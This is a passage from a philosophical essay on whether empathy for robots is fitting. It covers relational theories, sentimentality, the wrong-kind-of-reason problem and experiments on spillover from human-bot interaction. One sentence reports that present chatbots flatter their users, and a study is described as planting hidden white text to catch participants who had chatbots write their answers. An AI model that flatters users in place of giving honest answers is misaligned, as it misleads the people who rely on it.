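Calling identification with a robot excessive also requires a standard. Bryson and Kime offer a technical one, on which the public over-identifies with machines by crediting them with more intelligence than they have. By this standard Blake Lemoine, the engineer who believed that LaMDA was a person, plausibly over-identified. Inger did not, if she knows that the robot in the common room feels nothing. However, people can give a machine too much weight without believing anything false about it. A man can know exactly what his companion robot is and still repair it with money he had promised his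 sister. The objection to him is that his priorities are wrong, and a better understanding of robots may not change them. Wales doubts that people can simply train themselves out of empathy for machines, because they do not fully control how they perceive machines.

### Whether the response comes first

Bryson and Kime assume that we can first establish what a machine is and then correct our feelings to match. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel reject this order. Their view, known as the relational approach, is that moral standing arises from how people encounter and live with other beings.

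Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, sets out the usual reasoning about moral standing. Everything with a certain property, such as consciousness, has a certain moral standing. This entity has the property, so it has the standing. (To deny robots standing, the argument needs the stronger premise that *only* things with the property have that standing.) He doubts that anyone can be sure of either premise. People have been badly wrong before about which beings have moral standing, as when they denied it to slaves and animals. No one can observe another creature's mind directly, and scientists keep discovering new facts about fish and plants. He also dislikes the procedure because it dissects the creature from a distance, when people ought to attend to it as they meet it, in a particular place and with a particular history.

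In *Towards a social-relational approach*, part of an earlier article, Coeckelbergh keeps a role for properties as "features-as-experienced-by-us", which vary with the situation and the person. Language also shapes the experience. He cites an experiment in which Darling asked people to smash small robotic bugs, and they hesitated longer when the bug had a name or a story. For Coeckelbergh, this shows that a robot's standing depends, as a matter of description, on how people talk about it. But this is a finding about people's behaviour, and although calling a bug Frank may make someone reluctant to hit it, the name doesn't give the bug interests that could be harmed.

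Gunkel goes further, drawing on Levinas, who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what things are. For Levinas, other people confront us and we have to respond before we have worked out what they are. Gunkel applies this to machines, arguing that we have to decide how to respond to a robot before we have settled what it is.

Coeckelbergh's most vivid example is an artwork, *La Cour des Miracles*, by Bill Vorn and Louis-Philippe Demers. Its machines are bare metal structures that groan and seem to be in pain. The artists built them to arouse empathy in visitors who can plainly see that they are machines. Coeckelbergh answers the objection that this suffering is fake by asking how sure we can be about which suffering is real, even in people and animals. He recommends erring on the side of caution and responding first, in case the suffering is real.

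Like Coeckelbergh's argument from serious doubt, this advice holds only while the facts are unclear. A man who hears crying from a locked car on a hot day should break the window before he investigates. If he then finds a talking doll on the back seat, he was still right to break the window, but he has no reason to give the doll water. Levinas's claim is plausible if it means that we often have to respond before we know what we are responding to. Supporting concern for robots would require the stronger claim that we should still respond the same way once we know.

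The sharpest rejoinder is *Dangerous liaisons* (*AI and Society*, 2025). It is mainly about the moral status of human beings, which some philosophers also want to base on relations rather than on typically human abilities. It argues that people often relate morally to others in mistaken ways, and that social AI makes such mistakes more likely. Its makers design it to evoke moral responses by giving it traits and forms of interaction that matter morally among people and animals. So the appearance of a moral relationship with such a machine does not show that one exists. We need some further basis for judging whether people give moral status properly.

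Pity is some evidence of a victim because victims usually cause it, just as a high thermometer reading is evidence of fever because fever usually causes it. The reading stops being evidence of fever if the patient has dipped the thermometer in hot tea. Similarly, when a manufacturer has studied what causes pity and designed a product to cause it, the pity is evidence of the manufacturer's skill. This does not prove that the robot lacks moral status, but it does mean that people's responses cannot establish that it has any. The rejoinder has less force against pity that nobody planned. The engineers who kicked the robot dog were not trying to arouse pity, though they had given it four legs and a gait like an animal's.

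Barrow, in *Thinking unwise*, argues that Gunkel's version of the relational approach is as human-centred as the views it was meant to replace, since human beings still assess each case. Barrow also argues that it gives too little practical guidance. In Inger's care home, for instance, the staff may have to decide whether to pay for the robot's repair. Inger relates to the robot as a companion, while Poul treats it as a coat stand, and the staff cannot learn from the approach whose relation should count.

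*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) defends a return to basing moral status on properties such as rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness. These are all cognitive, so a clever robot might one day qualify for moral status even if nothing could go well or badly for it. To exclude such robots, the account must also require a capacity for welfare.

### Sentimentality

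The moral version of the objection comes from Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*. He was writing when Sony sold its AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts" and researchers hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely old people. He accepts that a sufficiently lifelike robot might relax its owner as a real dog does, and that some people might come to love one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

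1. The most important benefits of having a pet come from a relationship with a creature that has experiences of its own.
2. A robot pet has no experiences.
3. So owners can get these benefits from a robot only if they mistake it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
4. Deceiving oneself in this way is sentimental, and it breaches a weak duty to oneself to see the world accurately.
5. So it is wrong to design and sell robots that depend on this delusion or encourage it.

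Sparrow argues that a dog shares a walk with its owner because the walk is an experience for the dog too. Dogs also draw their owners in by surprising them, needing them and misbehaving. Sparrow considers it courageous to go back into a burning house for a dog, because we understand the love behind it, but foolhardy to go back for a bank book. The essayist Judith Donath, quoted in the RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?*, observes that people throw a ball for a dog because the dog likes it, and asks why anyone would play fetch with a robot that enjoys nothing. The RSPCA adds that people already do so happily.

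Sparrow objects to owners who think that playing with the robot pleases it. He need not object to every AIBO owner. He suspects that most of the first 90,000 or so buyers thought they were getting a clever gadget, and some owners enjoyed rewriting the robot's software.

The weak point is the third step, especially the word "unconsciously". If an owner says she knows AIBO is a machine, Sparrow can always answer that she unconsciously believes otherwise. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, denies that such relationships involve sentimentality. He draws on attempts by philosophers and cognitive scientists to solve the paradox of fiction, the puzzle of how people can be moved by characters they know do not exist. This is a promising way to answer Sparrow, because whatever explains how a reader can grieve for Anna Karenina without being deluded may also explain how an owner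 can be fond of AIBO while knowing it is a machine.

People who knowingly imagine things can also easily fulfil the duty to see the world accurately. Someone who sees the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal fulfils it by not believing that they are. Similarly, if a visitor told Inger that her robot was only a machine and she answered "of course", she would have met the duty, even if she then said good night to the robot. A resident with dementia who took a robot seal for a live animal would not have met it, but nobody would blame her. The complaint would be against whoever gave her the robot, just as Sparrow criticises the designers.

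However, sentimentality does not always involve false belief. A man may weep at a film, knowing that it is a film, and still be sentimental if he enjoys his own tenderness more than he minds the heroine's death. Robot pets could suit such a person well. Sparrow notes that owners can turn them off when they go on holiday, and that the demands of a real pet are much of what makes the relationship deep. An owner who prefers a robot because it lets him feel devoted without those demands has no false beliefs, and the comparison with fiction does not excuse him, since novels can be sentimental too. But this criticism concerns that owner's motives and does not apply to everyone who winces when someone kicks a robot.

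### Whether empathy already grants moral standing

In *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, Oliver Quick also denies that sympathy for a robot is a "sentimental mistake", but he does not appeal to fiction. He argues that people who empathize with a robot have already given it a minimal moral standing. By empathy he means something more basic than inferring or sharing a feeling. It is the perception of another as a being that has experiences, as when we see that a crying man is sad before we have thought about it. His argument has four premises:

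1. The feelings people have for a robot are genuine, and of the same kind as those they have for human beings.
2. To experience something as "an experiencing Other" is the same kind of experience, whatever that thing really is.
3. When people perceive an action as intentional, they perceive it as coming from an experiencing Other.
4. Anything that people apprehend as an experiencing Other is due moral consideration.

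Quick takes the first premise from the phenomenologist Edith Stein, who observed that love for someone is real even if that person turns out to be quite different. The fourth draws on another phenomenologist, Max Scheler, who defined brutality as disregarding another's experience while being aware of it. By this definition, someone who mistakes a human being for a log and treats him accordingly is not brutal, though Quick adds that this would be dehumanizing, which is also wrong. Quick holds that people who see a social robot as an Other and then ignore what they see make an error similar to brutality, but that people who don't see it as an Other do nothing wrong by disregarding it.

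The second and third premises are plausible as psychology. The first is too strong if it means that the feelings are identical, since the people whom Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues scanned felt more distress for a human victim than for a robot. But the argument depends on the fourth premise, which moves from how something appears to what we owe it. Quick defends this move by saying that people who experience a robot as an Other process the data correctly. People who see the equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal also process the data correctly, but a carpenter cutting two boards to match the lines would measure them instead of relying on how they look.

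Quick's account also has trouble with people who see no Other. Poul sees a robot as a coat stand, while Inger sees it as a companion, and Quick says that Poul makes no mistake. Yet he says that a slave owner who may see a man only as a tool dehumanizes him. The cases differ because the slave has a life of his own and the robot does not, but Quick wanted to do without facts of this sort. He can't appeal to a difference in experience instead, because neither Poul nor the slave owner sees anyone there. If he says that Poul rejects what is there to be seen, then hanging a coat on the robot becomes a minor case of dehumanization, which is hard to believe.

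Part of the argument still supports the claim that beating a robot can express cruelty. A man who vividly perceives his robot dog as suffering, and hits it harder for that reason, is brutal in something like Scheler's sense. This is a criticism of the man, but it does not show that he owed the robot anything.

For Quick, sympathy requires three judgments that empathy does not: that the suffering is serious, that the victim is not to blame, and that the victim matters to the sympathizer's own flourishing. He thinks a robot can meet the last condition if it appears to suffer and the observer believes that suffering is bad. But that belief does not by itself give her a reason to mind the appearance of suffering when she knows there is none, just as believing that fire is dangerous does not give her a reason to mind a painting of it.

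### Schmetkamp's reasons to empathize

Even if robots are not the kind of thing that calls for empathy, people might have good reasons to empathize with them. Schmetkamp considers three, one of which is strategic. People work better with a robot if they can tell what it is about to do. A nurse working beside a lifting robot is safer if she can follow its "intentions", as she might follow a colleague's. Empathy of this kind treats the robot as a tool and does not require the nurse to feel sympathy for it.

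The anti-barbarization reason comes from Kant, who held that people who do not care about others become hardened. Schmetkamp adds an Aristotelian version, in which taking up other perspectives trains people's emotions, imagination and judgement. She has doubts about the Kantian version in particular. She argues that it confuses empathy with compassion, since a sadist needs empathy to grasp what hurts his victim but has no compassion for him. She also finds it empirically unclear whether people who do not empathize with others must become barbarous.

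She prefers a pragmatist reason for empathizing with robots. People increasingly share homes and workplaces with robots. Empathy can help people learn about an unfamiliar way of being in the world, prepare for later machines and cooperate better with current ones. How people treat robots is also part of how they understand themselves as human beings and as members of democratic societies. She wants people to take robots seriously as partners "for their own sake".

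The appeal to better cooperation is close to the strategic reason that Schmetkamp found insufficient. The phrase "for their own sake" goes further, but a robot without welfare has no good of its own, so it is hard to see what acting for its sake would mean. Schmetkamp says that she leaves the robot's moral status open and that empathy, as she uses the word, is not yet caring. Her "should" therefore supports curiosity more than pity. It gives people a reason to wonder how a robot vacuum cleaner senses a room, but not to feel sorry for it when it gets stuck.

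### Changing the object or the machine

Wales accepts that empathy for a robot is mistaken about its object, but he does not want people to suppress it. He thinks the owners of very lifelike robots will have to choose between two kinds of damage. They can accept their empathy and still use the robot as an instrument, which means practising the attitude of a slaveholder, or they can deaden the empathy and practise a "mild sociopathy". His solution draws on Augustine (354–430), the North African bishop and philosopher who wrote about how signs point beyond themselves.

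Wales argues that the robot's behaviour is a sign of this kind. Engineers will train such machines on the emails, messages, books and movements of countless people, so whatever seems personal in the robot comes from real people. He thinks its owner should let the first rush of empathy happen, then deliberately empathise with those unknown people too, and be grateful for what they contributed. With practice the two responses may become one habit. Wales admits that this looks "oddly contrived", but he thinks an apparent person is an odd contrivance too.

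His proposal does identify someone with welfare to care about, but we pity someone for a particular plight. If a robot whimpers that it is afraid of the dark, its owner cannot pity the people behind the training data for that fear, because most of them probably don't have it. Gratitude fits them better, or the fellow feeling a visitor to a cathedral may have for the masons who built it. The proposal also works only for robots that have learned their behaviour from people. The whimper of a simple robot dog may come from a sound file that one engineer chose.

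It may be easier to change the machine. Under Flattery's principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", manufacturers would make fewer robots that seem to feel. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo have proposed a more general rule, the Emotional Alignment Design Policy, under which designers should make artificial beings that evoke emotional reactions suited to their real capacities and moral status. Designers can fail by evoking too much feeling, too little, or the wrong kind. A robot that has no welfare but screams when dropped evokes too much. Unlike Flattery's principle, the policy also rules out making a machine with real interests look like an ordinary object.

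If designers followed this policy, people's reactions could become a reliable guide again, which would partly answer the worry in *Dangerous liaisons*. But designers could follow it only if somebody had already found out, by means other than those reactions, which machines have moral status. The policy therefore does not support the relational view that the response comes first.

Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026), in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, make a related proposal for chatbots. A better design might show how certain an answer is, end the conversation when there is nothing more to say, and encourage users to think critically instead of flattering them as present systems do. Better information may well correct misplaced trust, which is their main concern, but it is less likely to correct misplaced pity. They note that people are polite to machines even when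 they know the machines have no feelings to hurt. To change such reactions, designers would have to change how the machine looks, sounds and moves, and perhaps give up some of the comfort a lifelike robot can provide.

### Possible, harmless or fitting

The comparison with fiction shows that people can empathize with robots, at least if imagining a point of view is enough for empathy. Schmetkamp's survey of theories supports this, and so do Quick's first three premises, since people's feelings can be genuine even when their object is not what it seems.

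Rodogno's reply partly supports the claim that empathy for robots is harmless. It shows that people who know what a robot is are not deluded when they empathize with it, which answers most of the objections raised against them by Sparrow and by Bryson and Kime. They might still give a robot too much of their time or money, or enjoy their own tenderness too much. Schmetkamp gives strategic and pragmatist reasons to think that taking a robot's perspective can also be useful. Wales and the defenders of better design are less sure that the empathy is harmless as it stands, so they want to redirect or prevent it.

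Only the relational approach and Quick's fourth premise were meant to show that concern for the robot itself is fitting, or to make the question of fit unnecessary, and neither succeeds if the robot has no welfare. Wales finds a fitting object for gratitude, but that object is other people. Sadness can also fit a story. It was right to find the end of hitchBOT's journey sad, as it is right to find Cordelia's death sad, but the sadness about hitchBOT fits the character that the researchers and their followers had made up together. To pity the machine in the Philadelphia street is to regard it as something for which life has gone badly, and that is false. Anyone who defends the pity by the good it does has to show that a benefit can justify an attitude that does not fit its object.

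## Whether a benefit to the carer is the right kind of reason

Suppose that saying good night to the robot helps Inger. She spends most evenings going over an old quarrel with her sister, but she forgets it while she talks to the robot and checks that the staff have left a lamp on for it, and afterwards she sleeps better. Whether robots really have such effects is a question for psychologists. But Inger knows that the robot has no welfare, so her sympathy does not fit it, and even if she does sleep better, it isn't obvious that this can make up for the mismatch. Anyone who defends concern for robots by its benefits to the person who feels it has the same difficulty, whether they draw on Løgstrup, Aristotle or Kant.

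### A prize for admiring a villain

If someone offers you a thousand pounds to admire a swindler, you have a reason to try to admire him, but the money does not make him admirable in the way that courage or generosity might.

Philosophers call the difficulty of separating these two sorts of reason the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. It is a problem for a popular theory on which a thing is valuable if people have reason to desire it, admire it or favour it in some other way. Unless the theory excludes reasons that come from prizes and threats, it implies that some worthless things are valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* discusses Roger Crisp's example of a demon who threatens to punish you unless you desire a cup of mud. The threat gives you a reason to desire the mud without making it any more desirable.

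*The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) quotes a more ordinary example from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who drew attention to the problem in 2000. You have a rich and generous friend who is touchy about envy and will give you less if he suspects you envy him. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it has no bearing on whether his possessions are enviable.

*The Wrong Kind of Reason* (Hieronymi, 2005) explains the difference by asking which question a reason bears on. If you are wondering whether the butler is guilty, his desire for revenge is relevant. Now suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly against him, and you are a terrible liar. Believing he is guilty would save your life, but that bears only on whether the belief would be good to have, not on whether he did it.

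A reason of the wrong kind can still be a good reason. In *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, Hieronymi (2013) points out that being a Capricorn is a bad reason of the right kind for believing that your day will go well, while the fact that the belief would cheer you up is a fairly good reason of the wrong kind. Inger might give both kinds of reason for her sympathy. "It sounds frightened" is a bad reason of the right kind, because it bears on whether anything is the matter with the robot but is poor evidence for it. "I sleep better" may be a good reason, but it is of the wrong kind because it doesn't bear on whether anything is the matter with the robot.

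Philosophers disagree about how to draw the line in general. Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, survey five proposals and find that none has won wide acceptance. But Inger's better sleep comes out as the wrong kind of reason on all five:

- It comes from her having the attitude, and not from any feature of the robot.
- It derives from another reason, namely her reason to want sleep.
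- It depends on the consequences of her sympathy.
- It does not bear on whether sympathy for the robot is correct.
- Other people who sympathize with the robot need not share it, since some of them sleep well anyway.

In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way avoid the problem by taking fittingness as basic instead of explaining it through reasons. On their approach, too, a benefit to Inger cannot make her sympathy fitting.

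Nobody would conclude from the demon's threat that mud is delicious. People make this mistake more easily when the reason is moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a cruel joke may be very funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it. Similarly, perhaps a decent person would feel sorry for a whimpering robot, but that doesn't mean the robot deserves pity. Cappuccio and colleagues come close to this mistake when they call robots moral patients because of what abuse does to the abuser.

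### What the benefit is a reason for

Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Allan Gibbard, deny that a benefit is ever a reason for an attitude. On their view, the demon's threat gives you a reason to *want* to desire the mud, or to try to desire it (perhaps with a hypnotist's help), but no reason to desire it. One argument for this view is that you cannot desire mud for the reason that a demon will otherwise punish you. Joseph Raz says people can conform to such reasons but cannot follow them directly.

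Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen disagree. They ask why good effects should give people reasons for actions but not for attitudes. They also repeat an objection from D'Arms and Jacobson about a courtier who has good grounds for anger at his queen but would suffer for showing it. Gibbard would say that the courtier has sufficient reason to be angry and sufficient reason to want not to be. If he felt exactly what he had reason to feel, he would be angry and wish in vain that he were not. It seems strange that he should have reason to be in that state.

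Inger does not need to take sides, because she does not need a hypnotist to make her feel sympathy. The manufacturer designed the robot to arouse it, and she only has to decide whether to go along with the feeling or talk herself out of it. This decision is an action, and Hieronymi argues that the distinction between right and wrong kinds of reason does not arise for actions, since whatever counts in favour of doing something bears on whether to do it. So her better sleep is an ordinary reason to say good night to the robot, to have the lamp left on and not to keep reminding herself that the robot is made of circuits.

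A benefit to the carer therefore supports only the two weakest of the four possible conclusions about concern for robots: that Inger's concern is permissible, and that she has some reason to act on it. The wrong-kind-of-reason problem does not count against a Kantian duty to protect one's compassion, since that duty rests on more than a benefit. But Inger's better sleep cannot make the robot a moral patient, just as the prize cannot make the swindler admirable.

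Balle writes that the responder's benefit gives "a normative reason for the permissibility of taking robots as moral patients". The benefit can be a reason to behave as though a robot were a moral patient, but not to judge that it is one.

*The Wrong Kind of Reason* also contains a point that helps Balle. For some states of mind, such as imagining and supposing, benefits seem to be the right kind of reason. If someone asks you to imagine that there is no heaven, the request is reason enough, without any evidence about heaven. So if Inger only imagines that the robot minds the dark, her better sleep can be a proper reason for imagining it. This is probably the best defence of first-person benefit, and it suits Balle's claim that people "imaginatively perceive" feelings in robots. But it does not extend beyond the imagining, just as an actor's good reason to imagine that he is king of Denmark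 gives him no reason to act as king offstage.

### Whether aiming at the benefit destroys it

People who think constantly about their own happiness tend to be less happy than people who care about other things. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen apply it to friendship. Suppose that only pleasure is valuable for its own sake, and that caring for a friend for his own sake would make you happier. Then your happiness is a reason to care for him, but you can't care for him for that reason, only for his kindness, his humour and what you have been through together.

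They take from this a test, which is that the right kind of reason must play a "dual role", both justifying the attitude and being what the person favours the object for. They then report Folke Tersman's counterexample, in which a demon wants people to admire him precisely for his determination to punish anyone who doesn't. His threat passes the test but doesn't make him admirable. The test therefore fails in some odd cases, though it describes friendship well.

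Inger's position also differs from that of a friend. A friend who stops thinking about the benefits of friendship can still care about the other person's kindness and humour. If Inger stops thinking about her sleep, she may find the robot funny or be used to having it around. These are good reasons to be fond of it, but nothing about the robot calls for sympathy.

Løgstrup distrusted people who work on their own goodness, on moral as well as practical grounds. According to Balle, he held that they lose sight of the other person and that their effort is only a more respectable form of self-absorption. Stern (2017) takes the title *Duty and Virtue Are Moral Introversions* from this complaint. One of Løgstrup's examples, retold in a review of *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, comes from a novel by Joseph Conrad. When a storm traps a despised sailor in a flooding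 cabin, the crew risk their lives to get him out without stopping to think. Once they have time for moral reflection, they begin to hate him as a malingerer.

The example shows that reflection can spoil a good impulse, but this crew reflected badly, and better reflection might have made them glad they had saved him. According to the same reviewer, Kees van Kooten Niekerk also objects that people can do something because it is right without thinking about their own goodness. This objection is a good defence of duty, since a man can stop beating his robot dog because he thinks it wrong, without admiring himself for it. The objection helps less if he stops in order to become a better person, because that reason is about himself.

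Balle's own argument has a similar problem. A reader who found it convincing might buy a robot to escape self-absorption, and would be doing what Løgstrup warned against. Balle can reply that he is judging a response people already have, not recommending that they seek it out, but then he cannot use the argument to urge anyone to start caring for robots.

Stern (2022), in *Murdoch and K. E. Løgstrup*, considers whether people can seek such an escape deliberately. Murdoch thought they could. After describing how the kestrel ended her brooding, she adds that we may also turn to nature on purpose, to clear our minds of selfish care. Stern gives three worries that Løgstrup might have had about this:

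- People who look at nature in order to escape themselves are still thinking about themselves.
- Thoroughly selfish people would not want to escape in the first place.
- Anyone who succeeded would be proud of it, and pride gets in the way of love.

Murdoch has a good reply to the first worry. Some activities draw people out of themselves whatever their reasons for starting. Someone may take up Russian to forget a divorce, but learning the verbs of motion will soon take all his attention. Stern calls the control people have over such outcomes "aspirational". A painter can set to work hoping the picture will be good, knowing that this is not entirely up to her. So aiming at the benefit need not destroy it, provided people can stop thinking about the aim once they have begun.

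Stern concludes that Løgstrup and Murdoch agree that such an escape requires something outside the self that is real, inexhaustible and not at the person's disposal. The Russian language has no welfare, but it meets this condition because its grammar does not change to suit the learner's wishes. A care-home robot that has only a dozen phrases and can be switched off meets it less well.

### Egoism and self-effacement

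Critics make a related charge against entire ethical theories. Michael Stocker imagined a hospital patient who thanks his friend for coming, then learns that the friend came out of duty. The patient would rightly be disappointed. To avoid motivating people in this way, a moral theory may have to require people not to act on the considerations that, according to the theory, justify their acts. Philosophers call such a theory self-effacing.

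Stocker aimed his criticism at theories based on duty or on good consequences, and many readers took it as a point in favour of virtue ethics. Simon Keller replied that virtue ethics is open to the same criticism, because a generous person thinks about what others need, not about her own generosity. Thomas Hurka argued that if virtue ethics tells people to be good for the sake of their own flourishing, anyone who acts from that motive is self-indulgent and so not virtuous. On his view, virtue ethics necessarily defeats itself, while theories based on consequences do so only in some circumstances.

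Julia Annas, who wrote *Virtue ethics and the charge of egoism*, answers that Hurka uncharitably reads virtue ethics as a form of egoism about flourishing. Pettigrove (2011), in *Is Virtue Ethics Self-Effacing?*, argues that critics misunderstand the role of flourishing and ideal agency in the theory, and that it can and should avoid being self-effacing. This seems right about virtue ethics in general, since a virtuous person can flourish by caring about other people's needs without aiming to flourish. The same reply is harder to make about robots, because a robot has no needs for a virtuous person to care about.

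The standard reply to the charge of self-defeat separates what justifies a way of life from what moves the person who lives it. Peter Railton argued that someone who believes in promoting happiness does not have to think about happiness all the time. A husband with this belief can nurse his wife simply because he loves her, as long as he would change his way of life if he came to think it did more harm than good.

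In one respect, Railton's reply works better for robots than for people. A wife might be hurt to learn that her husband's devotion depended, even distantly, on a theory about general happiness, but the robot cannot be hurt by the fact that Inger would stop saying good night if doing so began to keep her awake.

It works worse in another respect. The husband's wife has a fever, so when he stops thinking about his theory he still has a reason to fetch her a glass of water. Inger knows that the robot is not afraid of the dark, so its fear cannot be her reason for saying good night. She could persuade herself that it is afraid, but that would be the self-deception Sparrow objected to in the owners of robot pets. Or she could pretend that it is afraid, as part of a game. People who play cards to have a pleasant evening still try to win, and trying to win is part of what makes the evening pleasant.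 Similarly, Inger can say good night because the robot is nervous in her game, and cheerfully admit the next morning that the game helps her sleep.

So the benefit need not be self-defeating, even for someone who knows what the robot is. But she then benefits as she would from playing a game. Løgstrup had real needs in mind, and he gives no reason to expect as much benefit from a need Inger has made up.

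### A cat, a novel or a stick

If Inger's good night is valuable only because it takes her mind off the quarrel, then anything else that did this would be as good. A cat in the home might do it, or a chapter of a novel. She still has a reason to say good night to the robot, but the fact that a substitute would do as well shows that this reason gives the robot no claim on her. If the sick neighbour in the earlier example needs soup, the woman who cooks for him cannot meet his claim by finding a hobby that does her as much good.

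Some substitutes would also be better than the robot. Suppose the man across the corridor is lonely and would like someone to say good night to him. If saying good night to him helped Inger as much as saying it to the robot, it would be better because it would help him too. A defender of first-person benefit can answer that the man may be asleep or bad-tempered, and that Inger is now attached to this robot. These points matter, but they concern what is available to Inger and what she is used to, not anything she owes the robot.

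Now suppose the home is about to scrap the robot, and the staff tell Inger she may do what she likes with it. She hits it with her walking stick and finds this more relaxing than saying good night to it. She smashes it and sleeps well. Nobody sees her, and it does not affect how she treats anyone else. If all that counts is how much the treatment benefits her, she had more reason to smash the robot than to be kind to it. Defending kindness by its benefit to her therefore means defending whatever treatment helps her most, even violence.

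### How the three accounts answer

A follower of Løgstrup would say that mercy does not depend on comparing what different objects of mercy would do for us. A poem might free the Samaritan from his self-absorption as well as the injured traveller did, but it would still be wrong to leave the traveller in the road to read it. This answer works for the traveller, but a robot has no life for anyone to hold in their hands, so anything that benefits the carer as much could replace it. Balle seems to accept something like this. If attachment to robots damaged people's relationships with one another, he would consider rules requiring designers to build robots that "actively deter users from responding empathically", especially where people or animals who could benefit are nearby.

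The same follower would say that relaxation from the smashing was never the benefit he had in mind. Løgstrup placed hatred among the feelings that circle around the self, so if Inger was thinking of her sister with every blow, she was as self-absorbed as ever. But she may not have been thinking of anything, since hitting something hard can be very absorbing. To explain why this is not an escape from the self, a follower of Løgstrup would have to say that mercy aims at another's good and smashing does not. That is true, but Inger's kindness cannot aim at the robot's good either, because the robot has none.

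Virtue ethicists have a better answer to the smashing case. They distinguish a good life from a relaxed one, and hold that a person who enjoys cruelty is worse off for enjoying it. Sparrow would call it cruel if Inger imagined the robot begging her to stop and hit it harder, however well she slept afterwards, but not if she broke it up as she might an old wardrobe.

This answer depends on knowing what cruelty is before we know what is good for Inger. The smashing is bad for her because it is cruel, so the benefit to her character of refraining cannot be the basic reason against it. An attitude is cruel because of its relation to suffering, real or imagined, and we care about that relation because people and animals do suffer.

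Virtue ethicists have to distinguish being kind from refraining from cruelty when they consider whether someone else could take the robot's place. Inger can practise kindness just as well on the cat, and probably better on the man across the corridor, so she has no special reason to practise on the robot. But being kind to the cat doesn't make up for enjoying the robot's imagined pain. Like Sparrow's asymmetry between vice and virtue, this favours a reason not to be cruel over a reason to care.

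Kantians can say something similar. If the smashing dulls Inger's compassion, her duty to herself forbids it, however well she sleeps. The cat can replace the robot as an object of compassion. But if the smashing leaves her compassion unchanged, a Kantian who relies on this duty has no objection to it. The example leaves open whether her compassion changes, since it assumed only that she went on treating others as before.

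All three accounts therefore avoid the pure benefit view by appealing to mercy, cruelty or compassion. These matter primarily in how people treat beings who can suffer. How someone treats a robot is relevant only if it expresses or changes how that person responds to such beings.

The table gives the results for Inger's good night, if it helps her sleep.

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
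| Kind of reason | Does her better sleep make the robot a fit object of sympathy? | No, but it is a reason to say good night and to imagine that the robot minds the dark. |
| Self-defeat | Does she lose the benefit by knowing why she does it? | Not if she can become absorbed in the game. |
| Substitution | Would the robot have a claim on her if a cat helped her as much? | No, though she would still have a reason to say good night to it. |
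| Reversal | Should she smash the robot if that helped her more? | Yes, if only her sleep counts. No, if smashing it is cruel or dulls her compassion. |

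## Whether treatment of robots carries over to treatment of people

We assumed that after Inger smashed the robot with her walking stick, she went on treating everyone else as before. According to several arguments for moral concern, people cannot rely on this. The formative argument from character is that beating a robot dog makes a man crueller, and Kant's hardening argument, if we extend it to robots, is that it makes him harder towards people. Both are claims about cause and effect, so psychologists should be able to test them.

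### What a study would have to show

If a survey found that people who kick robots are also more likely to hit people, kicking robots might make people violent, or people who are already violent might do both. To support the first explanation, researchers would have to vary how people treat robots, preferably by telling some at random to be cruel and others to be kind or neutral, and then find a difference in how the groups treat other people.

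The difference would also have to last. A man who snaps at his children after an hour in a traffic jam has not become a worse father. In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin considered companion robots that might encourage empathy for other people. They thought such robots could probably change a user's mood or prompt a gift to charity, as advertising prompts purchases, but doubted that the robots of the time could have a lasting effect on anyone's character.

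No experiment so far seems to meet all these conditions. Researchers have mostly measured behaviour within minutes, and many varied what the machine was or did, not how people treated it.

### Experiments with chatbots and game-playing bots

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, come closest to testing the claim. They asked American supervisors to work with ChatGPT on a public statement for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints, and then on a related ethical dilemma. They randomly assigned each participant to praise the chatbot, blame it, be angry with it or stay neutral. Each participant then had five minutes to answer an email from Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a testing step before a product launch. The researchers hid an instruction in white text to detect participants who let a chatbot write the answer, and found 19.

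Two raters scored the remaining 151 emails without knowing whether each writer had blamed or praised ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, negative emotion averaged 2.21 among those who had blamed it and 1.38 among those who had praised it. The first group's emails were also more hostile. The instructions accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in negative emotion, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions.

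However, Bernays and colleagues do not report that either group differed from the neutral one, so blaming may have made people harsher, or praising may have made them gentler. The participants had also just read an example of how to express blame, and may have had those words in mind when they read about Jamie's mistake. They wrote to Jamie in the same session, so the experiment cannot show whether any effect lasted until the next day.

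Other experiments varied whether people thought they were dealing with a machine. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,261 participants in total, in which people spent two and a half minutes thinking up funny captions for a photograph with a partner. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but half the participants believed it was a person called Alex. They then rated a caption, "Im bearly full!", which they thought another participant had written. In both experiments, people who knew they had worked with an AI rated the caption lower. The effect was small, between 0.21 and 0.24 standard deviations, and it appeared even when people believed that the caption's writer would never see the rating.

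Participants had been more demanding towards the AI than towards "Alex", though no less polite, and Tey and colleagues think this demanding attitude spilled over. That is possible, but they did not vary how demanding people were. They also had no group that worked alone, so the AI may not have made anyone harsher. Instead, a few minutes with a friendly stranger may have made the participants who worked with "Alex" more generous.

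Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, used a much larger sample and measured behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can do better still by betraying a partner who cooperates. The 4,171 participants played ten rounds with a partner whom the researchers described as either a bot or a human, though it was always a simple program. They then played ten more rounds with a real person.

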